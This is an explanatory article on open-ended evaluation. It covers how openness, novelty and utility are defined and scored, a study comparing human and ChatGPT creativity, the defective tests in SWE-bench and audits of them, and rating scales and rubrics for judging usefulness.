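# Open-ended evaluation: tasks with many adequate answers and how their novelty and utility are scored

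## What makes a task open-ended, and how open can it be?

Open-ended evaluation assesses work on tasks that have many adequate answers. Teachers do it when they mark essays, as do panels choosing between bridge designs. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers methods for scoring a system's output when nobody could have written down the right output beforehand, as with a short story, a legal memo, a repair to a computer program or a proposal for an experiment. The scores mostly measure how useful and how new the output is.

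Tests with fixed answers are more familiar than open-ended ones. An arithmetic paper or a driving-theory exam compares each response with a known solution. Many AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test items developers use to compare systems, work the same way. Multiple-choice questions are their main format, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Such tests are easy to mark and leave little room for dispute, but they omit much of what people ask AI systems to do.

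A task is *open-ended* if it has many adequate answers and nobody can list them all in advance. An *adequate answer* is a response that does what the task asked, whether or not the task's author foresaw it. In a *closed-ended* task, the author can fix the correct answer, or a short list of correct answers, before anyone responds. An *answer key* is anything that fixes beforehand which responses count as correct, such as a letter on a marking sheet, a model essay or a set of tests that a program has to pass. Researchers also use "open-ended" in a different sense, for systems, such as simulations of evolution, that keep producing new things indefinitely.

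"What is the capital of France?" is closed. The key holds one word, and a response with a different city in it is wrong.

Fixing a bug in a program is an open-ended task, even when the requirement is exact. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order. A programmer could disable the payment button after the first click, make the server ignore repeated order numbers, or rewrite the payment step. Each of these would fix the bug, and each could be coded in many ways. Software teams usually judge a fix by running tests, but a good fix can fail a test that checks a detail the task never mentioned.

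*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 language models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", which is open in a further way. Time can be a river, a thief, or a landlord who raises the rent every year. The prompt specifies a subject and a figure of speech and almost nothing else, so it has no requirement like "the customer pays once" to test the result against. Readers can agree that all three metaphors are adequate and still argue about which is best.

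### Format, length and ease of checking

A task is open-ended, in the sense used here, when it has many adequate answers. People often use the term instead for the form of the answer, meaning a blank box rather than four options, and Zhou and colleagues use it in roughly this way. They rate test questions on a scale called Unguessability, which runs from 0, where the question gives the answer away, to 100, where guessing doesn't help, and they describe the top of the scale as a good open-ended question. The scale helps to identify tests that reward luck, but it has little to do with how many adequate answers exist. For example, "How many atoms are contained in 6.71 grams of sulfur?" is close to impossible to guess, yet it has one answer. An examiner can also turn an open task, such as writing a metaphor about time, into a closed one by listing four metaphors and asking which is best, but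 the answer key then reflects the examiner's taste.

Even researchers who study the difference between open-ended and closed tasks use the terms differently. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, treat every request for information as open-ended, even one for the capital of France. They then separate factoid queries, which a single verifiable source can settle, from analytical queries, which call for comparison, prediction or advice, such as one about the pros and cons of living in France. This division is close to the one between closed and open tasks but doesn't match it exactly, because "Foods high in protein" counts as factoid even though many different lists would satisfy the person asking. They labelled 3,077 queries from real conversations by hand and found 1,915 analytical and 1,162 factoid. The sample comes mostly from areas such as health, money and law, where bad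 answers do the most damage, so the ratio can't be generalised to all chatbot use.

Length is also a poor sign of openness. "Name one meaning of life" is an open request that a single word can adequately answer, while a complete list of the kings of France in order of accession runs to a page or more and is closed. Zhou and colleagues point out that combining ten simple additions into one exercise, and marking the whole exercise right or wrong, makes it harder without requiring more advanced reasoning. The combined exercise is also no more open than the separate additions.

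Openness is most likely to be confused with difficulty of checking, because so many open tasks are hard to mark, but a task can have either property without the other. A theorem may have many proofs, and mathematicians still find new proofs of old results. Yet a proof checker, a program that verifies that each step follows logically from earlier steps, can pass or fail any of them without a list of known proofs, including one that nobody foresaw. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) cites the mechanical proof checker as a way to provide a definite test of any proposed solution. A simpler example is a real chatbot request, classed as open by Jiang and colleagues, for a sentence whose last word is "apple". There are endless such sentences, and a child could check them. Conversely, the number of people alive on the first day of the year 1000 is a single figure, but no one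 can verify an answer.

A checker of this kind determines only whether an answer is adequate. Two valid proofs can differ in clarity, length and how much they teach a reader, so anyone who cares about those qualities must still make an open-ended judgement.

### Divergent thinking and ill-structured problems

The distinction has roots in psychology and early computer science. In the 1950s the psychologist J. P. Guilford separated *convergent thinking*, which follows logical steps towards one solution, from *divergent thinking*, which generates many possible solutions. A typical divergent-thinking exercise asks for as many uses as possible for a common object. Guilford's terms describe what a person does, and one task can call for both kinds of thinking. The programmer with the double-charging shop, for example, has to think of several repairs and then determine which will work.

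Early AI researchers treated open-endedness as a property of the problem. Walter Reitman wrote about ill-defined problems in *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems* (1964), and Simon credits him with the first extensive discussion of them. Reitman also studied a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. At first the composer had almost no constraints except that the piece should be a fugue, and Reitman called even that an open constraint, meaning one that the problem leaves partly unspecified. The other constraints arose as the composer worked.

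Simon listed six conditions that a problem must meet to be fully "well structured". One is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Another is a *problem space*, which represents the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way. The remaining conditions require, among other things, that the representation match the real world accurately and that all of this take only a practical amount of computation.

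Designing a house fails nearly all of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem. The architect starts without a complete test for a good house. No one can list all the possible materials (Simon includes ice and camel hides) or structures. The finished building also behaves in ways the plans did not predict. Doors stick, for example, and Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked. Architects still manage because they break the work into smaller problems that are well structured for a while, such as designing a heating system that keeps the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. Simon describes design as well structured in the small but ill structured in the large. Many requirements emerge only during the work, which makes it hard to write the marking criteria beforehand.

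Simon's larger claim was that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems. Even in chess, a standard example of a well-structured problem, the best move exists in principle but is out of reach of calculation, so players and programs rely on approximate estimates. Whether a problem is ill-structured also depends on how the solver approaches it. An architect who uses a standard plan no longer has an ill-structured problem, although the client's request is the same. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, connected this vocabulary to the modern one by contrasting puzzles with "open-ended, real-world problems" and discussing the attempt to capture the difference in Simon's terms.

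Structure in Simon's sense depends on what the solver has to work with, which is separate from openness, the number of answers that would be adequate. Choosing the best move in chess is hard to structure but usually has few right answers. The search for a difficult proof can also be ill structured, because it may require ideas from outside the original formulation of the problem, but the test of success is still exact.

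### Novelty and utility as matters of degree

When a task has many right answers instead of one, a scorer also has to consider how good and how new each answer is. Psychologists combined these two questions long before AI researchers took them up. What the field calls the standard definition of creativity, which Runco and Jaeger set out in a much-cited 2012 article, requires a creative product to be both original and effective. Versions of this definition go back at least to Morris Stein in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "useful", "effective", "worthwhile", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand" among the terms psychologists have used for the second requirement.

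Here, the *novelty* of an artifact (the thing produced) is how much it differs from a stated set of earlier artifacts. Its *utility* is how well it serves the purpose of the task. A chess opening may be new to a school club but old to grandmasters, and a paper bag is a good container for bread but a bad one for soup. A novelty score therefore means little unless the scorer states the comparison set, and a utility score means little unless the scorer states the purpose.

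Creativity is closely linked to the openness of a task. Teresa Amabile's 1983 definition, discussed in Simonton's *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), requires the task to be "heuristic rather than algorithmic", meaning that no known procedure leads straight to the answer. In a closed task, such as naming the capital of France, a novel answer is almost always a mistake.

Simonton argues that novelty and utility both come in degrees, and gives an example of the complete absence of each. A wheel invented in the twenty-first century would be useful but have no novelty. An aeroplane made entirely of cinder blocks would be novel but have no utility, because it couldn't fly. Most work lies between these extremes. Even Shakespeare's 154 sonnets vary, and Simonton notes that the last two appear only in complete editions, never in anthologies that select for merit. Patent examiners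 do treat newness and usefulness as yes-or-no tests, but for the practical reason that a patent must be either granted or refused.

Simonton therefore puts novelty and utility on scales from 0 to 1. The upper limit is a convenience, but the zero is essential because it marks the complete absence of the quality. Kim and Runco (2026) use the same range in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, which restates the standard definition in numbers. Such a scale can separate two adequate repairs to the double-charging shop. One might stop the second charge but slow every purchase by three seconds, while another might stop it with no drawback and so have more utility. Novelty also varies by degree. Compared with a set of English poetry, "time is a river" has almost no novelty and the landlord has more, and few readers would find it natural to sort the two into "new" and "not new". Putting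 an exact number on such differences is harder, and it depends on choices that the poem or program does not determine.

### How open are the things people ask chatbots?

Openness also varies by degree, and Jiang and colleagues tried to gauge it in everyday use. They selected 37,426 requests from WildChat, a public archive of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The selected requests were in English, non-toxic, addressed to GPT-4 models and between 15 and 200 characters long. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each request was meaningful, whether it was only a greeting or a question about the chatbot itself, and whether it called for a single answer or allowed several different and equally valid ones. The instructions to GPT-4o gave the square root of 64 as an example with a single answer and ideas for better communication at work as an example with several.

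The result was 26,070 open-ended queries, collected as Infinity-Chat, and 8,817 closed-ended ones, a ratio of about three to one. Creative writing of some kind accounts for 58.0% of the open-ended queries, while 23.6% ask for a concept to be explained and 19.3% ask for help solving a problem (one query can belong to several categories). The three-to-one ratio applies only to short opening requests in English. Longer prompts and later turns in a conversation might divide differently.

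The sorting is also rough for borderline queries, because GPT-4o could only choose between "single" and "multiple", and neither label fits them well. One query labelled closed is a request for an email thanking someone called Kathy for a quick reply and telling her that her invoice has arrived and is being processed. The content is fixed, but thousands of wordings would be adequate. One query labelled open is a request for the name of an optimisation technique used in machine learning, although a specialist could write a fairly full list of possible answers.

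To test the sorting, Jiang and colleagues recruited 86 people through the research platform Prolific and had three of them rate each of 100 queries from the open collection. The raters first said whether the query could reasonably have several different, similarly valid answers. A majority said yes for 89 of the queries, and at least one of the three raters said yes for every query. Because the sample included only queries that GPT-4o had labeled open, the check shows how often people disagreed with that label but not how many open queries GPT-4o labeled closed.

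A second question asked how many different, reasonable answers the query allowed. The replies divided as follows:

| Reasonable answers | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| More than 20 | 34.66% |
| 10 to 20 | 14.74% |
| 3 to 10 | 31.87% |
| Fewer than 3 | 18.73% |

Jiang and colleagues report that 81.27% of queries, the sum of the top three bands, allow three or more answers, and that 34.66% allow more than twenty. But shares of 100 queries would be whole percentages. The table's four percentages match 87, 37, 80 and 47 out of 251 individual ratings, so they are better read as shares of ratings, which means one query can appear in several rows. The 251 may be what remained of 300 possible ratings after some raters called a query closed and skipped the second question.

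Raters often disagreed widely about the same query. For one query, the three replies were "fewer than 3", "more than 20" and "more than 20". For another, they were "fewer than 3", "10 to 20" and "more than 20". Jiang and colleagues conclude that assigning a definite level of openness to a query is inherently difficult, but they did not test why the raters differed. One possible reason is that the question left each rater to decide what made two answers "different". Someone who counts "time is a river" and "time is a stream" as two metaphors will soon pass twenty, while someone who counts them as one idea may stop at six. The same ambiguity affects the programmer's task, which has a handful of strategies and an unlimited number of programs. The scale is also imprecise, because ten answers fit two of the bands and a request with 25 reasonable answers falls into the same band as one with a million.

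Claims that one task is more open than another therefore depend on first deciding how finely to divide the answers. Once that is decided, the ranking can be quite stable, and few people would rank a request for a poem as less open than a request for a synonym. Otherwise, a count such as "more than 20" depends as much on the rater as on the task.

Jiang and colleagues then measured how much language models repeat themselves on these queries and how people rate the responses, using tools common in the field. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. A *reward model* is trained on human preferences to give each response a numerical quality score. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A *rank correlation* measures how well two orderings of the same items agree, from -1 for exactly opposite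 orders to 1 for identical ones.

### People and ChatGPT on a freer and a tighter task

If openness comes in degrees, an AI system might do well on very open tasks and badly on more constrained ones, or the reverse. Charness and Grieco (2026), in *Creativity and AI*, tested this with two writing tasks. Their "open" task asked what the writer would create, and why, given the power to invent things by thought alone. Their "closed" task asked for a creative story containing ten required words, among them "cow", "planet", "zero" and "forgive". Both tasks are open-ended, but the second has more constraints. Anyone can check that a story contains the ten words, but the task has no answer key, and nobody could list all the stories that use them.

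The human answers, 40 for each task, came from students who had competed for prizes in an earlier laboratory experiment. ChatGPT generated another 40 for each task at varying *temperature*, a setting from 0 to 2 that controls how random its word choices are. Charness and Grieco then recruited 738 people on Prolific. Each read six answers to one task, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and scored each answer's creativity from 1 to 10. The answers appeared in random order, with no hint that a machine might have written any of them. The experiment produced 4,428 evaluations over three sessions, each using a newer version of ChatGPT than the last.

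| Session and model | Story with ten words: people | Story with ten words: ChatGPT | Free invention: people | Free invention: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, GPT-3.5 | 5.33 | 6.14 | 6.27 | 5.11 |
| October 2024, GPT-4o | 5.94 | 6.98 | 6.45 | 5.93 |
| April 2025, GPT-4.5 | 6.02 | 7.42 | 6.93 | 6.45 |

ChatGPT scored higher on the constrained story in every session, and people scored higher on the free invention. People's lead on the invention task shrank from 1.158 points to 0.478, while ChatGPT's lead on the story grew from 0.805 to 1.396. In the two later sessions, the raters also judged how unusual each answer was. They rated people's inventions as more unusual than ChatGPT's, by 6.02 to 4.97 in the last session, but rated ChatGPT's stories as more unusual than the students', by 6.60 to 5.84.

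Comparing scores between sessions requires some care, because the average human score rose by about 0.7 points on both tasks even though the human answers came from the same earlier experiment each time. Charness and Grieco suggest that the later raters were more generous. They also added "Please be as creative as possible" to ChatGPT's instructions in the last session, so part of the model's improvement may come from the wording. The gaps between human and ChatGPT scores within a session are more reliable, since the same people rated both.

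It is less certain that openness produced the reversal. The comparison used only one task of each kind, and the two differ in more than the number of constraints: one requires a narrative, and the other an invention and a reason for wanting it. Using more tasks and adding constraints step by step to the same request would separate these effects. The choice of human competitors also matters. Charness and Grieco report that Bohren and colleagues, who used the same invention question, found ChatGPT ahead of people. Charness and Grieco think this is likely because Bohren's participants came from Prolific, with a bonus only for the top tenth, while their own came from a student laboratory.

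The paper's best-known figure, that human imagination accounts for between 22% and 45% of people's score on the open task, deserves less weight than the raw scores. It comes from a model that treats a person's score as the sum of a part earned by following instructions and a part due to imagination. ChatGPT's score has the same first part, but the temperature setting replaces imagination, because Charness and Grieco assume that a machine has none. Subtracting one equation from the other makes "imagination" equal to the human lead plus the temperature, although temperature is not measured in creativity points. The published estimates confirm that temperature was added, since in each session the imagination term on the invention task exceeds the human lead by about 1.03, close to the midpoint of the temperature range. That addition makes up nearly half of the imagination estimate in the comparison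 with GPT-3.5 and about two thirds in the comparisons with later models.

GPT-4.5, the most recent of the three systems, came out in February 2025, so the half-point lead that people kept over it on the invention task may not hold for the models in use at the end of 2026.

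## What goes wrong when an open task is graded against a fixed key?

A fixed key can lead graders to reject an adequate answer that nobody thought of when writing the key, or to accept an inadequate answer that matches the key on the points it covers. A sound key to a closed task avoids both errors, but the key to an open task covers only some of the adequate answers and some of the ways to fail.

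A fixed key can reject adequate answers and accept inadequate ones. For example, the developers of an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice might test a repair by clicking the payment button and checking that it turns grey. A repair that makes the server ignore repeated order numbers fails this test because the button doesn't change, although no customer will pay twice. A repair that only greys out the button passes, although a customer who reloads the page can still pay twice.

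Rejecting adequate answers lowers a system's score and accepting inadequate ones raises it, but these errors need not cancel out. A faulty key wrongly rejects more answers from a system that finds unusual solutions and wrongly accepts more from a careless one, so it can change the ranking of systems as well as their scores.

### Scores that count shared words

For years, researchers scored translations and summaries by comparing their wording with a human-written text. BLEU, which a team at IBM introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts how many words and short phrases in the system's translation also occur in one or more human translations. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, mainly measures how much of the human text appears in the system's. Both take little computation and give the same result every time. But suppose the human text reads "The shop charged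 the customer twice". The sentence "A buyer paid two times for one order" shares no words with it and scores zero, while "The shop never charged the customer twice" contains all six of its words and means the opposite. Adding more human texts helps a little, but nobody can collect every good wording.

Comparing a program's text with a model solution has the same problem. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method rejects every valid repair that looks different from the recorded one. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample of 177 correct repairs in which 45 had different code from the developer's own, some because they changed a different part of the program. Unlike a translation, though, a program can be run, and testing its behavior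 should let differently written repairs pass.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, grades code repairs by running them. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an *issue*, a problem report on the project's public tracker, which a developer resolved by changing the code. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from before that change, and has to write its own change, called a *patch*.

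The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that are hidden from the system (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set already passed on the old code and must still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

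The tests for the reported problem come from the original developer's change, and developers usually write such tests to confirm that their own fix works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers had screened 1,699 for defects. In this set, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of one test per task for the reported problem, against 50 that check existing behaviour, so one line in one test can decide the result.

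The task django-16667 shows how grading an open task against a fixed key goes wrong. Django is a toolkit for building websites, and its SelectDateWidget lets a visitor choose a day, month and year from menus. Slak's bug report, *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, showed that anyone could crash a page by requesting it with 1234567821345678 as the year. The widget passed the number straight to Python's date function, which can't handle integers that large, and no code caught the resulting error. Slak described the crash and its cause in detail but didn't say what the widget should return for such a date.

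*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task to fix a date widget that crashes on oversized numbers. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0" for these numbers. For other invalid dates, such as 31 February, the widget already returns whatever the visitor submitted. A programmer who extended that behaviour to oversized numbers would stop the crash and follow the widget's own convention, but would still fail the task. This is an *overspecified test*, one that rejects some correct solutions because it checks details the task never stated.

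OpenAI describes two more cases. The tests for pylint-4551 import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the original developer chose and that does not appear in the issue, so a patch without a function of that name fails before any test can check its behaviour. In sympy-18199, the original change resolved three separate issues and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

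### OpenAI's audits

These cases came from an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. This total includes 35.5% whose tests enforced particular details of the code, 18.8% whose tests checked functions the task had not asked for, and 5.1% with other defects.

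OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, which makes defects more likely, so the 59.4% defect rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right, though, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, are defective.

A system can still pass an overspecified test if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code that many AI developers use for training, so such tests reward memory of the old fix more than the ability to devise a new one. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger tasks.

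OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, with five engineers on each task, the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the overall figure at about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so any defects in those weren't counted.

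The "broken" tasks include some whose tests are too lenient as well as some whose tests are too strict. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass. This helps explain how the best pass rate on Pro could reach 80.3%. If all the broken tasks, 30% of the benchmark, were impossible to pass, no system could exceed 70%. The best system must therefore have passed at least a third of them, either because the tests were weak or because the model guessed or remembered the missing details.

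### Finding overspecified tests automatically

Expert audits take a great deal of labour, and Aggarwal and Hu tried to replace them with two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A judge reads the task description and the tests but not the original fix or the rest of the code. The prompt describes a group of competent developers who know the project and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each writes a correct repair. The question for the judge is: "Would every such fix pass the evaluation tests?" Contrived repairs don't count, nor do repairs that handle only the exact example in the issue. The judge answers on a scale from 1 to 4:

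| Score | What the tests check | Do all reasonable correct repairs pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour that the task describes, almost word for word | Yes |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | Yes |
| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices, such as the exact wording of a message | No |
| 4 | How the programmer wrote the repair, such as a private function or a new name the task never mentions | No |

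The lower of the two judges' scores stands, so a task counts as overspecified only if both judges give it 3 or 4.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the method on 206 tasks that they had not used to develop the prompt. Human audits had already identified 112 of these as overspecified, and the judges flagged 100 of them (89%). The other 94 appeared sound because three human annotators had found no fault with their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 AI systems on the public leaderboard had solved them with differing patches. The judges flagged four of these 94 tasks (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of them, which is the main reason for requiring two judges to agree.

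In each of the four apparent mistakes, both judges had identified a real choice that the task left open but the tests fixed, such as the order of items in a list. Nearly every AI system made the same choice as the original developer, so the test looked fair. High pass rates may therefore mean only that AI systems have similar habits, which can make an open task look closed. The validation used clear-cut cases at both ends, so the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

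The method flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). The Verified figure is striking because OpenAI had screened that set to remove this defect. Harder Verified tasks were flagged more often, from 13% of those that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes to 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound on which to measure false alarms.

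The top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the rest. This gap alone does not prove that the tests were unfair, because the flagged tasks might be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, changing only requirements that the task had not specified. They accepted a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the original fix and all previously passing patches passed it. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the reported problem but had broken nothing else.

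When failed patches were graded again with revised tests, 1,331 (61%) passed. In django-11790, for example, the task is to restore the maximum username length to the login form's HTML. The original test required the program to store the limit as the integer 255. When the test checked the HTML instead, 22 of 23 failed patches passed, including one that stored the limit as the text "255" and produced identical HTML.

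A looser test also lets through bad work, so we can't conclude that 61% of the failed patches were correct. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 120 of 417 failed patches (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120, and in four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. When the model was free to leave the control tests unchanged, it always did. This supports the distinction between flagged and unflagged tasks, though the evidence is weaker because the same model had been one of the judges.

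If every answer regraded as a pass counted, each of the top 30 systems would pass 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit.

### Tests that are too weak

Weak tests on the same benchmark instead raise scores by accepting incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives the example of django-10973, a request to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The password has to go in an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test used only the password "secret", so it accepted 25 patches that never converted the password to text and would fail on a password stored as a number.

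Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps by first having a language model write tests for parts of the changed code that the original tests never ran. They then had it produce subtly wrong versions of the original fix. Whenever a wrong version passed all the tests, the model wrote a new test to catch it. The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, almost one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as errors of logic and 35 as incomplete repairs.

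On average the 30 systems lost 14.6 percentage points, while Aggarwal and Hu's regrading would add a median of nine. These figures shouldn't be subtracted from each other, because the two studies regraded different patches and used slightly different lists of leading systems. Together they show that a system's pass rate on this benchmark can be higher or lower than the share of tasks it can really solve.

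Ma and colleagues give an even larger estimate. They had an AI auditor search for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the original fix, and Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on Verified fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. They describe this 26.8-point drop as a share of the passing patches, but that share is 31.5%. The audit also counts any difference that a new test can detect as an error, so it again treats the original fix as an answer key. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier audit, PatchDiff, in which people examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the original fix. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct.

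### Why curing one error can cause the other

A patch must pass every test, so adding a test can only shrink the set of patches that succeed, and loosening one can only enlarge it. Neither change separates good patches from bad unless someone decides what the task requires. That decision can be a close one, as in the password example. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue without mentioning numeric passwords, so a strict reader could call the new test overspecified, but a careful programmer might say that anyone handling passwords should have thought of them.

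Yu and colleagues' method included a step to remove tests that depended on details of the original fix, yet when they checked all 500 tasks by hand, they found such tests in 53 and corrected them before reporting results. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that it measures the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of correct patches those tests would reject.

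Loosening a test can make it accept wrong answers. Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, used to store its data in its own folder in the user's home directory. The issue behind pylint-4661 asks for the data to go in the standard folder for application data, but the hidden test requires the folder for temporary cached files. None of the top 30 systems passed, but Aggarwal and Hu found that all 30 patches passed once a model had loosened the test to accept any full path containing "pylint", except the old location and others directly in the home directory. The loosened test would also accept "/tmp/pylint", which nothing in the issue supports.

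Writing tests that avoid both errors is hard even when that is the goal. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) judges AI-written tests against collections of correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup produced tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the original fix for 59.29% of tasks. Its tests accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21%. However, the benchmarks' official tests determined which patches counted as correct, and some of those tests may be faulty too, although the benchmark's makers removed tasks whose tests looked defective.

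Another approach is to screen tests before a benchmark is released. *SWE-sweep* (2026) admits a bug only if any reasonable repair should pass its tests. One rejected test expected the version number 2.18.1 as a pair of numbers, so a repair that returned all three would have failed. In a sample of 50 admitted bugs, all four human reviewers approved the tests for 47, and three of the four approved them for the rest. A sample of 50 with no defects is still compatible with defects in up to about 6% of the collection, and reviewers can miss valid repairs that none of them has thought of.

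### Checking any answer against a specification

A more thorough remedy, where possible, is to have a machine check any proposed answer, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Programmers can do this with a *formal specification*, a precise statement of the conditions a program's result must satisfy. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every allowed input, whereas tests try only a few.

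Ma and colleagues used AI agents to write specifications for all 500 Verified tasks. In one of them, matplotlib-24177, a plotting library sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it set the edges of the plot wrongly. The specification mainly requires that the plot's bounding box contain every point and that each of its four sides touch at least one point. These conditions determine the correct box but not how to calculate it, so a program that goes through the points in order and one that sorts them first would both pass.

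A specification can also demand more than the task requires, so Ma and colleagues tested theirs on thousands of small programs in three verification languages. Of these, 5,050 should have passed, including 3,483 correct solutions that ordered the steps differently from the reference solution or used a different algorithm. Another 11,068 should have failed, among them the original bugs and deliberate near misses. The specifications classified every program correctly. Ma and colleagues had revised or rejected any specification that got a case wrong, which makes the perfect result less surprising. Language models also wrote the programs, so the test covers only the alternatives those models produced.

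The specifications still rely on the original fix to define a correct result. Ma and colleagues designed them so that any program that meets one also passes SWE-bench's hidden tests. If that holds for django-16667, which is one of the 500, its specification must also demand "0-0-0", and the programmer who returns the submitted values fails again. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem in scikit-learn-26194, where the issue proposes capping a list of thresholds at one, but the hidden test requires the first threshold to be infinity. Their specification had to include infinity, although nobody could have inferred that from the issue.

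Other tasks, such as writing a short story, have no conditions comparable to the two on the histogram's box. Even in programming, Ma and colleagues could not build a specification for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, mostly because the request was to rename or move code without changing what it computes. Writing a good specification from the issue alone is also hard. When Claude Opus 4.8 tried, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was covering too little of what the issue required.

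Even a perfect specification can only pass or fail an answer. A proof checker, for example, passes a valid proof whether it is new or centuries old. Two programs that draw the right box get the same verdict even if one takes a millisecond and the other a minute. With a time limit, a program that barely meets it would still get the same verdict as one that runs a hundred times faster. A marking checklist with points can give partial credit, but it too can require one approach and penalise the rest.

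## How is usefulness scored when there is no key?

Without an answer key, a person or an AI model has to read each response and judge how well it serves its purpose. The judge can rate the response on a scale, award points against a checklist of criteria, or choose between two responses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that benchmark makers rarely explain why they chose one method over another. The choice matters because different methods can rank the same responses differently.

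### Ratings on a scale

The most direct method is to ask a reader for a numerical score. German law examiners, for example, grade written case solutions from 0 to 18, according to Nagl's (2026) review, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*. Charness and Grieco's raters scored stories and inventions from 1 to 10.

Scores mean little unless readers agree on what they stand for, so some scales have *anchors*, which are descriptions attached to points on the scale. Aggarwal and Hu, for instance, gave their AI judges a description for each of the four scores a software test could receive. Without anchors, each reader must decide whether a 5 out of 10 means "just good enough" or "poor". Anchors don't make the steps between scores equal, however. Averaging treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, even if the first separates useless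 responses from usable ones and the second separates two excellent ones.

Ratings can also *drift*, meaning readers become stricter or more lenient over time. A teacher who has just marked ten weak essays may give the eleventh a higher mark than if they had read it first. Strictness also differs between groups of readers, as it probably did between Charness and Grieco's sessions.

Nagl describes two ways examination boards catch drift in marking. Markers first practise on a common set of scripts, and the board later slips in scripts whose scores it already knows. If a marker averages 13.5 on hidden scripts with an agreed score of 12, the board knows the marker has become about 1.5 points too generous and can retrain the marker or adjust the marks. This check works best when the error affects all scripts equally. It can miss a marker who is generous only to long answers, and Nagl cites evidence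 that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. AI judges need similar checks because their scores vary between runs and they also tend to favour long answers.

### Rubrics: criteria, weights and a pass mark

A *rubric* replaces a single overall score with a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the email give the invoice number?"

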